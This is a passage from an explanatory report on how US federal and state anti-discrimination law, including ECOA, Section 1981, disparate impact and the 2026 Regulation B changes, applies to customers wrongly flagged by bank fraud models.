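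A flagged customer who is refused an account would bring her main federal claim under Section 1981, an 1866 law that gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts that white citizens have. It covers race, including ancestry and ethnic background, but not sex, age or religion. She has to prove that the bank discriminated intentionally and, since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, that it would have given her the account if not for her race.

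Section 1981 can also apply to the debit card payment, because it protects the benefits of an existing contract. ECOA normally doesn't apply, since she is spending her own money. If she had used a credit card for the groceries, ECOA would have applied, but the bank generally wouldn't have had to send her its reasons for declining a single purchase.

| | Credit card application | Deposit account application | Debit card payment |
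|---|---|---|---|
| Does ECOA apply? | Yes | Not unless she also asks for credit | Not normally |
| Must the bank give reasons? | Yes, if she asks | Not generally | Not generally |
| Must she prove intent under federal law? | Disputed | Yes, under Section 1981 | Yes, under Section 1981 |

State law can add protections. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers businesses of all kinds, including banks, and protects more characteristics than Section 1981, among them sex, religion, citizenship and primary language. It usually requires proof of intent too, but New Jersey allows some claims based on unequal effects alone.

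The gaps in federal law matter for the age disparity that Feedzai measured. An older American wrongly refused a credit card could bring a claim under ECOA, but one refused only a deposit account would have no claim under ECOA or Section 1981.

### The attempt to cover bank accounts

In March 2022 the CFPB tried to extend protection to products other than credit by changing its examination manual so that examiners would treat discrimination as an unfair practice. According to Banking Dive, the aim was to root out discrimination even where fair lending laws might not apply.

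The test for an unfair practice, which the CFPB later applied to the account freezes at Wells Fargo and Bank of America, weighs harm to customers against benefits, regardless of the bank's intent. Under the 2022 policy, an examiner could therefore have questioned a fraud model that wrongly closed far more accounts in one ethnic group, although the bank could have cited fraud prevention as a benefit.

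The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued in Texas that September. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Texas federal district court invalidates CFPB exam manual changes* (2023), they mainly argued that Congress had let the CFPB enforce anti-discrimination principles only in specific circumstances. Clearinghouse's case record, *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Consumer Financial*, also lists their objections that the agency hadn't asked for public comments and that its funding was unconstitutional.

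On 8 September 2023 Judge J. Campbell Barker ruled for the business groups, holding that the CFPB's funding was unconstitutional and that Congress had not clearly given the agency such broad power over discrimination through the word "unfair". Cooley's *Texas Court Strikes Down CFPB Policy Expanding UDAAP Authority to Prohibit Discrimination* (2023) notes that he cancelled the manual update and barred the CFPB from enforcing the policy against the groups' members.

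The CFPB appealed in November 2023. In May 2024, the Supreme Court upheld the agency's funding in a different case, which undermined Barker's first ground but not his second. No appeals court ruled on the second, because the CFPB dropped its appeal after the change of administration. The appeals court dismissed the appeal on 30 April 2025 at both sides' request, as Orrick (2025) reports, and the CFPB can't revive it.

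### Disparate impact in three steps

Disparate impact is the US doctrine under which a neutral practice can be illegal because of its effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA, described a three-part test. A practice could break the law if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

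Suppose a bank's fraud model wrongly rejects 10% of honest Black applicants for a credit card and 4% of honest white ones.

The applicants would first have to show that the model has an unequal effect, and the result may depend on how they measure it. The bank rejects 10% of honest Black applicants and 4% of honest white applicants, so honest Black applicants are 2.5 times as likely to be rejected. But if the applicants compare approval rates, 90% and 96%, the ratio is 0.94. That ratio would pass the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from US employment law, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. With 1,000 honest applicants in each group, chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the applicants could argue that it is real even though the ratio is close to 1.

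Applicants who claim that a bank's fraud screening is discriminatory probably couldn't calculate how often it rejects honest people in each group, because nobody knows for certain which rejected applicants were honest. They would have to start from the share of all applicants the bank rejected in each group, and the bank could reply that the groups had different fraud rates.

**Business need.** Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but the bank would still need evidence that this model serves that aim, such as the share of fraud the model catches and the costs used to set its threshold. If precision and recall were equal in both groups, the bank could argue that the gap in false positive rates came only from a difference in fraud rates. It would find it much harder to defend a gap that came from wrong labels or poor data on Black applicants.

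Studies of fairer models matter most in deciding whether the bank had a less harmful alternative. Feedzai trained a model under a fairness constraint, which greatly narrowed the gap in false positive rates between age groups but missed about seven more frauds in every 1,000. Rejected applicants could argue that such a model met the bank's need just as well. The bank could argue that the extra frauds are a real cost and that results from one European bank may not apply to its own customers.

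Applying this method to race would be difficult. US rules generally bar card lenders from asking applicants about race, except to test the lenders' own compliance. Even then, lenders generally can't use the answers to judge applications. Setting separate thresholds by race would be intentional discrimination.

Checking the identity of everyone the model flags would avoid these problems. If the check cleared 80% of the flagged honest applicants in each group, wrongful rejections would fall from 10% to 2% for Black applicants and from 4% to 0.8% for white applicants. Black applicants would still be 2.5 times as likely to be wrongly rejected, but the gap would shrink from 6 percentage points to 1.2.

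### The change in federal policy

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. An executive order can change what federal agencies enforce, but not the meaning of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

In July 2025 the OCC, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation made a similar change that August. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes such changes as part of a wider effort to curb fair lending supervision. Examiners can still look for intentional discrimination, but they may no longer question a fraud model that rejects more Black applicants for no obvious reason.

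The CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the change unaltered. The final rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Under the new text, a neutral practice breaks ECOA only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis.

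A bank would still break the law if it used ZIP codes in order to reject Black applicants, but probably not if its model learned on its own that certain ZIP codes were risky, even if the effect on applicants was the same.

The CFPB bases its reading on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the consequences of an action, for example by banning practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA has no such phrase. The agency argues that its predecessor relied only on ECOA's legislative history, including a 1976 report in which a Senate committee invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

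Opponents point out that the Supreme Court has also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the housing law that doesn't mention effects. They add that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. The CFPB replies that the housing section is accompanied by an exemption that would be pointless without disparate-impact claims, and that there are different degrees of intent.

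The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, though with little analysis, and two have assumed without deciding that the Act allows them. Courts don't have to follow the CFPB's reading of the Act, so a rejected applicant can still bring such a claim. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes down the rule, and a bank would probably rely on that defence.

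Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check for disparities, since other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The CFPB declined to add anything to the rule, so the lenders did not get a clear assurance.

### Lawsuits and state law

Two groups of opponents have sued to overturn the rule. The first filed its complaint, NFHA (2026), in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. Casey (2026), in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*, reports that the plaintiffs fear the change will allow discrimination against Black people, Latinos and other minorities. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026), they argue that the rule contradicts ECOA and that the CFPB didn't follow the required procedures. They also challenge the appointment of the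 CFPB's acting director.

The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and an association of community developers filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) presents their arguments against the rule. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing that day. A court could reject the rule because of how the CFPB adopted it, without deciding whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

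States can still enforce their own laws. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

New Jersey's disparate-impact rules have been in effect since late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop them. Its lawyers call them "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the rules push lenders towards choices based on race, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Under the rules, a bank that operates nationwide may have to test a fraud model for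 unequal effects in New Jersey, although federal examiners no longer look for them.

### The fair banking order

While withdrawing from disparate impact, the administration increased its scrutiny of banks that refuse or restrict services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because they disapprove of a lawful business for political reasons. On 7 August 2025 Trump signed an order targeting these practices, called *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*.

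The order directed bank regulators to look for past and present policies of this kind and to penalise banks where appropriate. It also directed them to remove "reputation risk", the danger that a customer might damage a bank's public image, from their guidance. It calls for banks to base their decisions on individual, objective assessments of risk.

Among other things, the order objects to government suggestions, made after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, that banks flag payments containing words such as "Trump" or "MAGA". Such a rule could easily flag honest people, since almost everyone who uses those words in a payment is doing nothing illegal.

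The order doesn't help most wrongly flagged customers. It doesn't cover race, sex or age, and it gives customers no new right to sue. It also addresses a bank's reasons, not its error rates. Suppose a model flags donations to religious charities more often because many of them send money abroad. The order would clearly apply if the bank had singled out the charities for their religion, but a higher false positive rate alone wouldn't prove that.

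### What a bank can't tell the customer

A customer who has to prove intent to discriminate needs to know why the bank acted, but the law sometimes forbids the bank to say. US banks must report many suspected crimes to the Treasury in a suspicious-activity report, generally when at least $5,000 is involved and they can identify a suspect. They must not tell the customer about the report or reveal anything that would show whether one exists. Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. The secrecy is meant to avoid warning criminals, who might move their money or destroy evidence.

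A bank must keep the report secret but can disclose the facts behind it. If it closes an account after a forged cheque, it can tell the customer that the cheque was forged, but not whether it reported the matter. A cautious bank may choose not to explain any closures, because explaining only some could reveal which customers it has reported.

The secrecy of suspicious activity reports is a much weaker excuse for not explaining a declined $40 grocery payment, which a bank would rarely need to report. It also doesn't remove the duty to give reasons for refusing credit. The bank can keep any report secret and still tell the applicant that it couldn't verify their identity.

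These limits make it harder to sue. The customer generally can't obtain the report through a lawsuit, and the law protects banks from liability to customers for filing one. An honest customer may lose an account, never learn whether the bank reported her, and have no way to compare her treatment with that of other customers.

### Should unequal effects be enough?

The best argument for liability without intent is that a fraud model can badly harm one group without anyone intending it. Its developers may not know applicants' race, and the disparity may come from old labels or missing data. Many commenters on the CFPB's proposal said that this made disparate impact particularly important for automated models.

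If the law requires intent, a bank that discovers the disparity and does nothing may still not be liable. In a 1979 case on constitutional rights, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. A bank that keeps an unfair model because replacing it would be expensive is acting in spite of the effect.

The strongest opposing argument is that fear of liability may lead banks to treat individuals differently by race. Separate thresholds for each racial group, the simplest way to remove a gap in false positive rates, would do that. The CFPB also worries that lenders will avoid useful new models because they can't predict the effects on each group. A bank might also have to defend a gap caused by thieves impersonating members of one group, which it can't control.

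Supporters reply that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders using protected characteristics to avoid liability. Some add that lending, unlike university admissions, isn't a competition for a fixed number of places. That is only partly true of fraud checks, since a bank that keeps its overall false positive rate fixed can lower one group's rate only by raising another's.

The three-part test also answers some of the objections, because a gap in error rates isn't illegal by itself and a bank can keep its model if no less harmful one would work as well. The case for liability is therefore strongest when a bank refuses a change that would cost it almost nothing, such as a quick identity check before it rejects anyone. The test is much less clear when a fairer model would let through noticeably more fraud, because the old commentary didn't specify how much worse an alternative could be and still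 meet the bank's need.
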